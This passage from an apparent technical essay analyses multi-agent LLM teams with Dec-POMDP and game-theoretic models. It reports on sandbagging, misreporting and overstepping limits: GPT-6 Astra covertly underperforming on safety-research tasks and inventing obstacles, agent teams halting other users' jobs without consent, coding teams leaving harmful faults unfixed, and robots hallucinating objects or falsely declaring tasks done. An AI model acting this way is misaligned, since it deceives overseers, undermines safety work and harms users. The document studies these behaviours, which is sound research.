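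The objection therefore doesn't rule out representing the team as a Dec-POMDP. The company's standard is enough to define R, and conclusions about the best possible joint policy hold even if the agents have never received a reward.

The common reward R affects the agents' behavior through the planner in the tiger problem and through the training algorithm in a trained team. Without a planner or a training algorithm, nothing in the Dec-POMDP makes the agents tend to do what R rewards. The value of the best joint policy is then an upper limit on how well the team can do, and the team may be far below it. Defenders of the Dec-POMDP can reply that developers train language models to follow instructions, so a team should act roughly as if it were maximizing whatever the instructions describe. That is a claim about how well the Dec-POMDP predicts the team's behavior, and experiments can test it.

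### When a goal can be a number

The first premise hides another difficulty, since the designer's standard may not fit into a number at all. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that it always will: any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, and between lotteries that lead to one history or another. The preference must satisfy five axioms:

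- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which of them the designer prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
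- Temporal γ-indifference: putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on that step.

They prove that a preference satisfies all five if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that a history's value is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

and the designer prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. The last axiom is the one that lets the reward depend on the current step alone. Making a backup violates it in many projects, because a backup is worth something only if a later step deletes the data.

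Abel and colleagues also prove that some tasks have no suitable reward that ignores history. In an example with the structure of their simplest case, an agent goes through two files and either tests or skips each one. The designer considers testing both files, skipping only the first and skipping only the second equally good, but does not accept skipping both. To make the three acceptable policies equal, a reward that ignores history must give skipping the same value as testing in each file, so skipping both earns the same total too. Subtracting one point per skip ranks the three acceptable policies above skipping both, but no longer makes them equal.

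This problem is easy to solve in a Dec-POMDP because the state can include the whole joint history, so the reward for the second file can depend on what happened in the first. More generally, R can stay at zero until the last step and then equal the value of the entire run. Bowling and colleagues likewise observe that the first four axioms are enough once the reward may depend on everything so far. They warn that computing such a reward requires a complete memory of the history, which a program has if it logs the whole run.

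The first four axioms are harder to get around, and ordinary instructions can break them. For example, "never reveal the customer's password, and otherwise pass as many tests as you can" violates continuity if read strictly. No number of passed tests makes up for any risk of a leak, so no lottery between a perfect program and a leak is exactly as good as a useless program with no leak. If the designer tries to express this instruction as a reward anyway, with 1 point for passing all the tests and −1,000 for a leak, an agent that can pass them only by risking a leak should accept any chance of a leak below 1 in 1,001. A finite Dec-POMDP has finitely many deterministic joint policies to rank, so a large enough penalty selects the right one, but that penalty may have to be extremely large.

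Completeness fails when the designer has no view on how much readability a given gain in speed is worth. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals whose parts the designer can compare and measure on one scale. Using several separate reward numbers avoids part of this limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward can mark those policies as the acceptable ones. But the standard Dec-POMDP allows only one reward number, and "the highest value" has no single meaning when there are several.

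### Comparisons in place of scores

A designer who can't write down a reward may still be able to tell which of two finished pieces of work is better. The preference-based Dec-POMDP relies on such comparisons. It keeps the agents, states, prompts, responses, transitions and horizon of the LLM Dec-POMDP, but replaces R with a latent reward R\* and a function P(τ, τ′). P indicates which of two complete runs of the team on the same task, τ or τ′, has the higher total of R\*. The learning agents are supposed to see only the results of these comparisons. The goal is still the joint policy with the highest expected total of R\*, so the agents still have a common reward.

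Training repeats a cycle. The current agents produce one run, and a comparator, such as a copy of the same agents, produces another. An annotator picks the winner and discards ties. The training program keeps 4 of every 20 pairs and uses them to train the agents in one of two ways.

The two-stage method first trains a reward model, a network that assigns a number to each turn. It assumes that the chance of τ beating τ′ is

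Pr(τ beats τ′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R̃(τ) − R̃(τ′)))

where R̃ is the network's total for a run. If one run scores a point higher than the other, it should win about 73 percent of the time. The program then draws four runs per task, scores them with the reward model, and makes the runs that beat the group's average more probable. The direct method skips the reward model and raises the probability of each winning run relative to the losing one, with the agents' original probabilities as the baseline.

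The annotator in this formulation always gives the same verdict on the same pair of finished runs, so its comparisons show which run is better but not by how much. In the tiger problem with one step to play, both agents should listen, which earns −2, because opening the same door blindly earns −15 on average. If the penalty for both opening the tiger's door is cut from 50 to 3, the six outcomes in the reward table keep their order, so an annotator would give all the same verdicts. But opening the same door blindly would then earn 8.5 on average, so the agents should do that instead. Comparisons between lotteries, which Bowling and colleagues' axioms do cover, would reveal the difference. The missing information matters less in the tool-use and travel experiments, where both agents see the whole request.

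The experiments used pairs of small Qwen models that could not communicate. The table gives percentages on problems held out from training.

| | Summaries, score | Code, tests passed | Tool calls, correct | Trip plans, sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Trained on R\* itself | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Two-stage method | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
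| Direct method | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Two-stage method, comparator sees everything | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |

Learning from comparisons works to some extent. On summaries, the two-stage method achieves about 90 percent of the improvement that training on R\* gives, but on code it achieves half and on tool calls a third. The direct method does very well on summaries but makes the trip plans worse. The test sets are small. The one for code has only 16 problems, each worth more than 6 points, which is too few to tell the two methods apart.

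The last row is the most informative about decentralization. Here the comparator was a single larger model with access to the joint history. Its runs should have been better examples, yet the coding pair ended far below its starting point. According to the paper, the agents learned from behavior they could not reproduce with only their own histories. A similar problem arose when the preference data came only from the untrained coding agents. One agent did all the work and the other stayed idle, no matter how much data the researchers added. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of good cooperation in the data.

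These results provide little evidence about goals that nobody can write down, because a program, rather than a person, compared the runs by computing R\* from a formula. The formula for summaries doesn't even use the post. The training program also used the values of R\* to choose which pairs to keep, which a designer who could only compare runs couldn't do. For goals that can't be written down, the paper suggests a learned reward model or another substitute measure.

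### Two readings of one instruction

Some researchers would rather state the goal in words than use numerical rewards. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that language preserves what a designer means better than a formula does. They concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different language models may turn the same sentence into quite different reward functions. Agents in a team that interpret the goal differently may then have no common aim.

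Suppose a user tells two coding agents to make a report page load faster "without breaking anything". One agent writes the function that fetches the data, and the other writes the page that displays it. Each can keep the old data format or switch to a faster one. If they choose differently, the page crashes. If both switch, the page is fast and passes every test, but another department's script, which no test covers, stops working. Agent 1 takes "anything" to mean what the tests cover, while Agent 2 takes it to mean everything that worked before the change.

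| What the two agents do | Value on agent 1's reading | Value on agent 2's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both switch | 10 | 4 |
| Both keep the old format | 4 | 10 |
| One switches, the other keeps | 0 | 0 |

If each agent assumes that its partner reads the sentence the same way it does, agent 1 switches, agent 2 keeps the old format, and the page crashes, which is the worst outcome on both readings. Each agent has correctly solved a different Dec-POMDP. The designer's standard still exists, because the user meant one thing or the other, but the agents have no common aim.

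A modeler can restore the common reward by making it depend on what the user meant and including that meaning in the hidden state. Each agent's reading is then a noisy observation of the meaning. Suppose the two meanings are equally likely and each agent reads the sentence correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. If both follow their own readings, the expected reward is 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × 4 = 6.56. If both always switch, whatever they think the user meant, it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. So the best joint policy without communication ignores both readings. Asking the user would raise the expected reward to 10 if both agents heard the answer, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 3 points.

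This advice comes from an ordinary Dec-POMDP and is useful to whoever designs the team, but it doesn't describe two agents that each trust their own reading. Predicting what those agents will do requires a separate reward for each.

### The same task, different behavior

Two studies from November 2026 found that changing a team's organization or the wording around a task matters beyond its effect on what the agents know and can do. That should not happen if instructions give a team its aim.

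In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine running the same model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both goals on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Catching 95 percent of cases means treating at least 27 of the 28, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treats no one without sepsis.

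The team consisted of a project manager, who split the work into eight modules, and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. We therefore can't infer much about the gap on one task from the gap on another.

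When two goals can't both be met, they define a reward only once someone decides how many dollars a missed patient is worth. The single agents and the teams behaved as though they had chosen different values. A team with the same priorities as a single agent could also score lower because it coordinates badly, and this seems to explain part of the gap, since teams ran the complete program on real data less often and so discovered fewer of its failures. But teams of Mythos Preview agents were also less likely to try to fix a harmful failure once they had found it. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent that can easily repair a serious fault should do so no matter whose module it is in. Coders that leave the fault alone are acting as if each had a separate reward for finishing its own module.

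Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. The gap shrank to 4 points when their regression controlled for whether anyone had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. One reason for caution is that another Claude model labeled these behaviors with access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

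The most effective remedies were a few sentences of text. When the manager named one coder as the safety lead, with authority over every module, the team caught 26 percentage points more of the cases. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. All the coders could already edit any file, so naming a lead changed only what some prompts said, not the possible actions, their effects or the designer's standard. A Dec-POMDP can represent the extra words, but nothing in the model would lead us to expect them to matter so much.

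OpenAI found a similar effect in a single agent, according to its report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. It gave its GPT-6 Astra model pairs of matching coding tasks, one of which looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. The code differed only in its names, comments and documentation, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anyone who modeled the checklist as Astra's reward would predict equal scores on the two versions.

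The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also removed every run whose recorded reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the programs that scored Astra's responses during that training gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for either refusing or doing the full job. OpenAI couldn't establish that this program caused the behavior. If it did, the three kinds of reward did not all match in this system, because OpenAI wanted full work or an open refusal, while the signal rewarded a hidden shortfall and the agent learned an aim that matched the signal.

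Astra also sometimes reported obstacles that didn't exist. A teammate that took those reports as evidence about the task would plan around the false obstacles, even if its own aim were exactly what the designer intended.

### A reward for each agent

In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the payoff of an agent with mixed motives as

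uᵢ(a) = αᵢ × (its private payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) × (the team's payoff)

where αᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If every αᵢ is zero, all the agents share one payoff and the game is a Dec-POMDP again.

To help choose between the two models, they also define an agent's deviation gain as the most it could add to its own expected reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. At the best joint policy of a Dec-POMDP, every agent's deviation gain is zero, because any change that helped one agent would help the team, and the policy would not have been the best. Now suppose two researchers share a computing budget that covers only one job. The first researcher's job is worth 2 and the second's is worth 10, so running the second job gives the highest total. But an agent rewarded only for the first researcher's job gains 2 by submitting that job early, which lowers the group's total by 8. When the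 joint policy that the designer wants leaves some agent with a positive deviation gain, the stochastic game is the better model of what will happen.

This is most likely when the agents answer to different people, or when a developer has trained them on separate scores. The game is also better for predicting agents that interpret the same instruction differently, even if they all work for one user. But a modeler who uses it gives up a single best joint policy and has to identify several aims instead of one. The Dec-POMDP is simpler if the question is only how well a team could do by one person's standard.

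*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents with different users in four simulated settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight budget that was too small to cover all the jobs. The researchers explained their deadlines and the consequences of missing them, but the agents never saw the values the scoring program assigned to the jobs. Teams of agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible total value with Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent with Sonnet 5. A single coordinator serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent with Opus 5 and 32 percent with Sonnet 5.

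The total value of all jobs is a common reward in the sense that the designer judges the team by it, but no agent was told to maximize it. Teams of GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than episodes of the same scenario without it. Under the common reward, stopping another user's less valuable job can therefore be the right move. The job's owner would see it differently, and only the game model represents the owner's loss.

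The clearest evidence that lacking a common aim causes harm comes from a setting in which four users each wanted a code change merged before a deadline. Teams delivered 81 percent of the achievable value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 percent for a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead, which dropped the last change in its first message. Both models' teams reached 97 percent. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead, so their improvement seems to have come from the shared ranking. The tests were small, with five episodes for each of three scenarios.

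Separate aims can't explain all of the difference between teams and coordinators, because a coordinator also has every user's request in its context. In a third setting, personal assistants placed a group order, and one user had a special request. In at least 94 percent of cases, the request was sent to the assistant that placed the order, but it was in that assistant's context at checkout in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Claude episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1 percent of these reruns honored the request, compared with 45.5 percent without the rule. An assistant with exactly the same aims as the whole group could also have placed the order without reading the request.

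## Who acts, when, and what they tell each other

A Dec-POMDP has a fixed set of agents that all act at every step, as the two agents in the hallway do. In many teams of language-model agents, a lead agent starts helpers partway through the job, the helpers finish at different times, and one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt.

### A team that grows during the job

Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (June 2025) describes the research feature of the chatbot Claude. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window and sends back a condensed version of what it found. The lead agent combines these findings into a report, and a separate pass adds the citations. In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for its subagents to finish before continuing.

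A modeler can write this team as a Dec-POMDP by listing every agent that might run: the lead agent, five subagents and a citation agent. The state records which agents are running, and an agent that isn't running can only wait. Starting a subagent is one of the lead agent's actions, and the instructions it writes are the subagent's first observation. Suppose the lead agent plans at step 1, three subagents start searching at step 2 and take 4, 6 and 11 turns, the lead agent writes the report at step 13, and the citation agent works at step 14. The seven agents take 98 actions over the 14 steps, and 74 of these are waiting.

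The list of agents can be finite as long as something limits the number of helpers. A cap on tokens or running time does this, even if helpers can start their own. The joint policy is fixed before the job begins, even though the lead agent makes up its helpers' tasks as it goes along. This is possible because each helper's policy is the language model itself, which already has a response to any instructions it might receive. The lead agent's instructions only determine which part of that policy is used.

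Making the lead agent wait limits what the team can do. Suppose the shortest search shows, at step 5, that the longest one is pointless. If the lead agent could read this result right away, it could stop the longest search at step 6 and save that subagent six turns. Actual agents might still do worse if they could read results early, because the results would arrive while they were busy with something else.

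theaiengineer reports in *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* that the system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may come from reading more text rather than from good coordination. In 2025, Anthropic considered such systems a poor fit for jobs in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it thought most coding tasks offered less parallel work than research. Groth's orchestrator has since been assigning parts of a software project to coding agents.

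### One agent's output in another's prompt

Liao and colleagues argue that the standard methods of multi-agent reinforcement learning may not suit such teams, because these methods assume that all the agents act at the same moment. In their example, one agent writes the prototype of a function and another refines it. They propose a new model, the Flex-POMDP, which adds a dependency function D. If D(aⱼ, aᵢ) = 1, agent i sees agent j's action before choosing its own. If N(i) is the set of agents whose actions agent i sees, and oᵢ is its own observation, its policy has the form

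πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, actions of the agents in N(i))

D can change from step to step, and an orchestrator or a routing program can set it. If D is zero everywhere, the agents act independently, as they do in a Dec-POMDP.

The dependency function changes what a team can do within one step. Two agents that must make the same call, heads or tails, can choose it at random and still always match if the second agent hears the first one's call. Similarly, a main writer that sees the helper's function knows whether it returns a list or a yes-or-no value.

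A Dec-POMDP can express the same thing by splitting the step in two. The helper writes while the main writer waits, and then the main writer works with the helper's function in its prompt. The state has to record whose turn it is and what the earlier agents wrote. With n agents, one step becomes at most n steps. An orchestrator that sets D becomes one more agent, whose actions change the state. The conversion fails only if two agents each have to see the other's action before choosing their own, which no real team could do.

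A Dec-POMDP can describe any team that a Flex-POMDP can. The Flex-POMDP is a more convenient notation because D shows directly whose output goes into whose prompt, which Liao and colleagues use in their training method. In their later version, Flex-MG, agents act on the global state instead of private observations. This version covers less than a Dec-POMDP does because it leaves out teams whose agents can't see the whole state, such as the agents in the hallway, who don't know where the tiger is.

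Macro-actions handle tasks of different lengths more neatly than long sequences of wait actions. Amato and other researchers introduced them to Dec-POMDPs, partly for teams of robots whose tasks take different amounts of time. An agent chooses its next macro-action when its current one ends, whatever the others are doing. If each search counts as one macro-action, the research team makes only six choices: the plan, three searches, the report and the citations. But a subagent can't reconsider mid-search unless the macro-action's stopping condition allows it.

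### The case for concurrent agents

La Malfa and colleagues want agents to run concurrently by default, with sequential calls as the exception. An agent may receive new data before it has finished with the previous batch, and older research on multi-agent systems has standard remedies for this, such as storing the data or telling the sender to wait. They searched the literature from 2022 to 2025 for work that models or discusses asynchronous interaction between language-model agents and found 22 examples, while a list they cite has more than 1,400 articles on language-model agents. Even those 22 rely on conversations and on software that isn't natively asynchronous.

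This is a fair complaint about the software, but it is less of a problem for the Dec-POMDP. If two agents save the same file at the same moment, their saves form a joint action, and the transition function gives the probability that each version survives. The state can include a queue of unread data. The probabilities are hard to find because the order of events depends on how fast each model is and how busy the servers are. A joint policy that works best at one set of speeds may do badly at another.

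La Malfa and colleagues also surveyed the environments in about 110 papers on teams of language models. Most of these environments were partially observable, discrete and deterministic, and the great majority used text. A Dec-POMDP can describe such environments. La Malfa and colleagues argue that no environment containing language models is fully deterministic, because the models' responses vary, but in a Dec-POMDP this variation belongs to the policies, and the transition function can stay deterministic.

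They also criticize natural language because it can be ambiguous and long messages take a lot of computation to generate. "A car is coming", for example, may be a piece of information or a warning. For routine exchanges they prefer structured languages such as KQML, a 1990s standard in which the format of a message shows whether it is, say, a question or a statement.

La Malfa and colleagues also present views opposed to their own. One is that orchestrators and fixed workflows, which several companies' tools rely on, may be all the coordination a team needs. Another is that natural language is good enough even for large teams, and researchers have found ways to reduce how much of it agents use. One method cut token use by 28 to 73 percent, and another cut prompt tokens by 22 percent and response tokens by 18 percent on average. La Malfa and colleagues reply that both methods need tuning that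 doesn't transfer to new tasks.

### What a message costs

In the basic Dec-POMDP, a message is an ordinary action, so an agent that writes to its partner does nothing else at that step. The Dec-POMDP-COM, as Seuken and Zilberstein define it, instead gives messages a separate channel. It adds a set of messages Σ and a cost for sending each one, with zero cost for sending nothing. At each step, the agents first act and observe, then send messages, which arrive immediately.

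Seuken and Zilberstein prove that the Dec-POMDP is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds explicit messages between agents. To convert a Dec-POMDP-Com into a Dec-POMDP, they make two copies of each state, one for acting and one for communicating. Messages become actions, and each agent can observe any combination of messages from the other agents.

The separate channel makes it easier to work out whether messages are worth sending. Suppose the tiger agents have two steps to play and each message takes c points from the team's reward. Both listen, and then each sends a message only if it heard the tiger on the left, so silence means it heard the tiger on the right. On average, they send one message between them and the team earns 10.8 − c. Without communication the team earns −4, so this plan is better when c is below 14.8. The plan relies on messages arriving immediately and never getting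 lost. When agents work at different speeds, an agent may be silent only because it is still busy.

For language-model agents, much of the burden of communication comes from reading. If ten agents each send a 500-token message to all the others, they write 5,000 tokens in total but read 45,000. Each agent reads 4,500, so two rounds of messages would overfill an 8,000-token context window. A modeler who penalizes only writing will understate the burden of long messages.

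Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which first appeared in 2002, used a model of this kind to check existing rules for when agents should speak. One rule, from a system called STEAM, applies when an agent notices that the team has reached its goal. The agent tells the others if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that some of them haven't noticed, C_mt is the cost if they carry on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a coding agent sees that all the tests pass. If its partner would miss this with probability 0.2 and waste work worth 10 points, the message is worth sending at any cost below 2. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM communicates too much in many kinds of problems. Their own test for whether to send the message is more accurate, but it has to add up rewards over all possible sequences of states and observations.

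### When free messages make a team into one agent

Pynadath and Tambe also proved that when sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no plan is better than having every agent send everything it observes and choosing the best actions based on that. The theorem assumes that each agent can send its whole observation at every step, and that all messages arrive immediately and without errors.

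To prove this, they take any other plan, even one in which agents keep quiet or lie, and suppose it earns K. If the agents share everything instead, each agent can work out which messages the other plan would have produced and how that agent would have acted after receiving them, and then act the same way. The team behaves as it would have under the other plan and earns K again, so it does no worse by sharing everything.

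Agents that share everything all have the same history, so together they can do exactly what a single controller could do if it received every observation and chose every action. The Dec-POMDP is then a POMDP, which is easier to solve in the worst case. In the tiger problem, this controller gets two independent observations per step, and its highest expected total reward over two steps is 10.8.

The proof also requires that the agents remember everything, share one reward and have common knowledge of the model, meaning that every agent knows the model, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Learning to Communicate in Decentralized Systems* (Allen, Goldman and Zilberstein) adds two conditions for a related result, that the agents share a language and that their messages can express what they intend to do as well as what they have seen. Intentions matter because two agents with the same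 information may still have two equally good ways to continue, such as both using a list of primes or both using a yes-or-no function.

### The conditions for agents that read text

Language-model agents have particular trouble sending whole observations. If prompts are limited to 8,000 tokens and responses to 1,000, an agent needs eight responses to pass on one full prompt. If all five agents in a team shared their full prompts, each would have to fit 40,000 tokens into a window of 8,000.

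Anthropic lists tasks with more information than fits in one context window among those its multi-agent systems handle best. These tasks are divided among agents because no single agent can take in all the information at once, so they don't meet the theorem's condition. If every agent could read everything, the main remaining reason to use several would be to save time.

Agents therefore send summaries. A summary loses nothing of value if it keeps everything that could affect the team's best decision, but the subagent writing it doesn't know what the others have found. Suppose one subagent reads that a company changed its name in 2019 and leaves this out as trivial. Another subagent finds a lawsuit against the company under its old name, and the lead agent never connects the lawsuit to the renamed company.

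Agents also don't always receive messages immediately and correctly. Software may deliver a message long before the text enters the agent's prompt. In Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, the special request nearly always reached the assistant placing the order, but the assistant often checked out without reading it. A sender therefore can't assume that its partner knows what it sent, so the agents don't have common knowledge of it. An agent that has read a message may also lose it later, when its context window fills up.

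Allen and colleagues model agents that receive every message but don't fully understand it. Each agent assigns a probability to each of several possible translations of its partner's messages. Suppose the main writer in the coding pair receives the message "helper done". It gives probability 0.6 to a translation in which "done" has a 0.1 chance of meaning "tested", and probability 0.4 to one in which that chance is 0.9. The probability that the message means "tested" is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

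The agents revise these probabilities as they see what happens next, which works only if the environment exposes their mistakes. If the main writer has misunderstood what the helper's function returns, a failed test will probably show it, but nothing will correct a misunderstanding that no test covers. Language models start with far more shared language than Allen and colleagues' agents do, but they may still understand "done" differently in a particular project.

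If the conditions hold well enough, a team that can communicate should do about as well as one coordinator that sees everything. Paliskara and colleagues' results roughly fit this prediction. Their teams fell far behind a coordinator when the agents served different researchers, but not when agents merging code shared a ranking of priorities. The ranking gave the agents something close to a common reward and was short enough for all of them to read.

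### Two household robots that talk

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tests whether messages bring two agents' pictures of the world closer together. It uses PARTNR, a set of household tasks for simulated robots, such as putting an apple on the kitchen counter and a book on the shelf. One agent controls a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid, and only the humanoid can clean, fill or pour things and switch them on or off. The agents start in different rooms, and each has a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen.

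The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they couldn't communicate. In the second, sending a message used up a turn, as an ordinary action would in a Dec-POMDP. In the third, an agent could attach a message to any action for free, and its partner's messages appeared in its prompt automatically. The main results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to send messages sparingly when a message used up a turn:

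| | No messages | A message uses a turn | Messages are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 70.6% | 52.9% | 41.2% |
| Joint decisions in which both chose the same action on the same target | 94.1% | 1.5% | 22.4% |
| Messages per task | 0 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Overlap between the objects each had seen | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Overlap between the objects each had seen or heard about | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

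Messages nearly eliminated the duplicated work, but the agents completed fewer tasks. When a message used up a turn, the success rate also fell for the other two models, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. Encouraging Sonnet to send more messages didn't help under either condition.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. When messages used up a turn, the agents mentioned objects, furniture or rooms 511 times. In 337 of these mentions, neither agent had seen the thing mentioned; the sender had made it up or was predicting what it would find. Only 59 mentions were of something the sender had seen and the partner hadn't. When messages were free, the agents kept sending nearly identical status reports.

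In one task, the robot told the humanoid where it had put a toy pineapple and exactly which command to use next. The pair completed the whole task, compared with only a third of it without messages. In another task, the two agents agreed that they had finished when they hadn't, and their score fell to zero.

The overlap in the table is the number of things on both agents' lists divided by the number on at least one list. Suppose two robots have each seen six objects, four of them the same. The overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. If the first robot mentions one of the two objects that only it has seen, the overlap rises to 5/8. If it instead mentions two objects that neither has seen, both go on the second robot's list, and the overlap falls to 4/10. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left out mentions of things that neither agent had seen, messages raised the overlap by 0.19 when they used up a turn and by 0.06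 when they didn't.

This measure adds an invented object to the receiver's list but not to the sender's. A robot that writes about an invented shelf may well act as if the shelf exists, and then the two agents agree and are both wrong. The measured fall in overlap therefore overstates how much the agents disagree. Two agents that each search the whole house will end up with the same map, so the high overlap without messages isn't a sign of good teamwork.

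The drop in completed tasks doesn't depend on this measure, but it's unclear how many tasks were tested. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report 100 in one place and 80 in another. The success rates don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of either total, though they all would out of 51. The models are also old, and newer ones may invent fewer objects.

All of this is consistent with Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, which is about the best joint policy and gives no reason to expect particular agents to use a channel well.

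### Suggesting an action instead

Agents can also coordinate without sending their observations. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2026) proposes a method in which each agent sends only the joint action that looks best from its own point of view. To infer what its partner believes, an agent lists the beliefs the partner might have and discards those that would have led to a different suggestion. In one example, a single suggestion reduces twelve possible beliefs to two. The agent then combines the remaining beliefs with its own and acts as a central controller would.

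In the tiger problem with two steps to play, this earns the agents 10.8, as much as if they had shared what they heard, whereas following one agent's suggestion would earn 7.5. After listening once, an agent that heard the tiger on the left suggests that both open the right-hand door, and the suggestion reveals what it heard. If both suggest the right-hand door, the product of their beliefs gives a probability of 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97, that the tiger is on the left, and they open that door. If their suggestions differ, they listen again.

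With three steps left, an agent that has listened once suggests listening again, whichever side it heard the tiger on, so the suggestion gives no information about where the tiger is. Asmar and Kochenderfer report results close to those of a central controller when suggestions rule out enough of the possible beliefs, but this suggestion does not rule out enough.

Agents can send short suggestions instead of whole observations, but the receiver has to know its partner's policy to interpret them. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's experiments, a central program computes all the policies in advance, so each agent knows exactly what its partner would suggest in any situation. Suppose one of the agents speeding up the report page suggests that both switch to the new data format. A partner that doesn't know this agent's policy might infer that it has checked every script that uses the old format, when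 it has only run the tests.

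## Conventions and shared pretraining

Two agents that have to read each other's messages or call each other's functions can usually do so in more than one good way. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all the agents pick the same one. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is having a helper function return yes or no. A planner that writes every agent's policy also chooses the conventions, but agents from separate makers need another way to arrive at the same ones.

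### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If they can't tell the levers apart, they can only guess, earning 0.1 points on average.

Now suppose one of the levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. Two strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time.

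Researchers usually train teams by self-play, in which agents practice with their future partners or with copies of themselves. A pair trained this way settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and scores 1. It never settles on the 0.9-point lever, because agents that train together can always do better. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, the same agents mostly fail.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating at a first meeting between agents that were made independently. Hu and colleagues treat it as a problem for the agents' designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, and ask which learning method the designers should agree on. The designers don't know which Dec-POMDPs their agents will face and can't compare the resulting policies.

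### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' answer, other-play, uses the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP. A symmetry renames states, actions and observations without changing any probability or reward. In the lever game, each of the 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. Swapping the 0.9-point lever with one of them changes the rewards, so it is not a symmetry.

Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest value J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes

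J_OP(π) = the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

In practice, training works like this:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent.
2. Each agent sees and acts through its own renaming, so agent 1's lever 3 may be agent 2's lever 7.
3. The program computes the reward as usual, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning method adjusts the policies.

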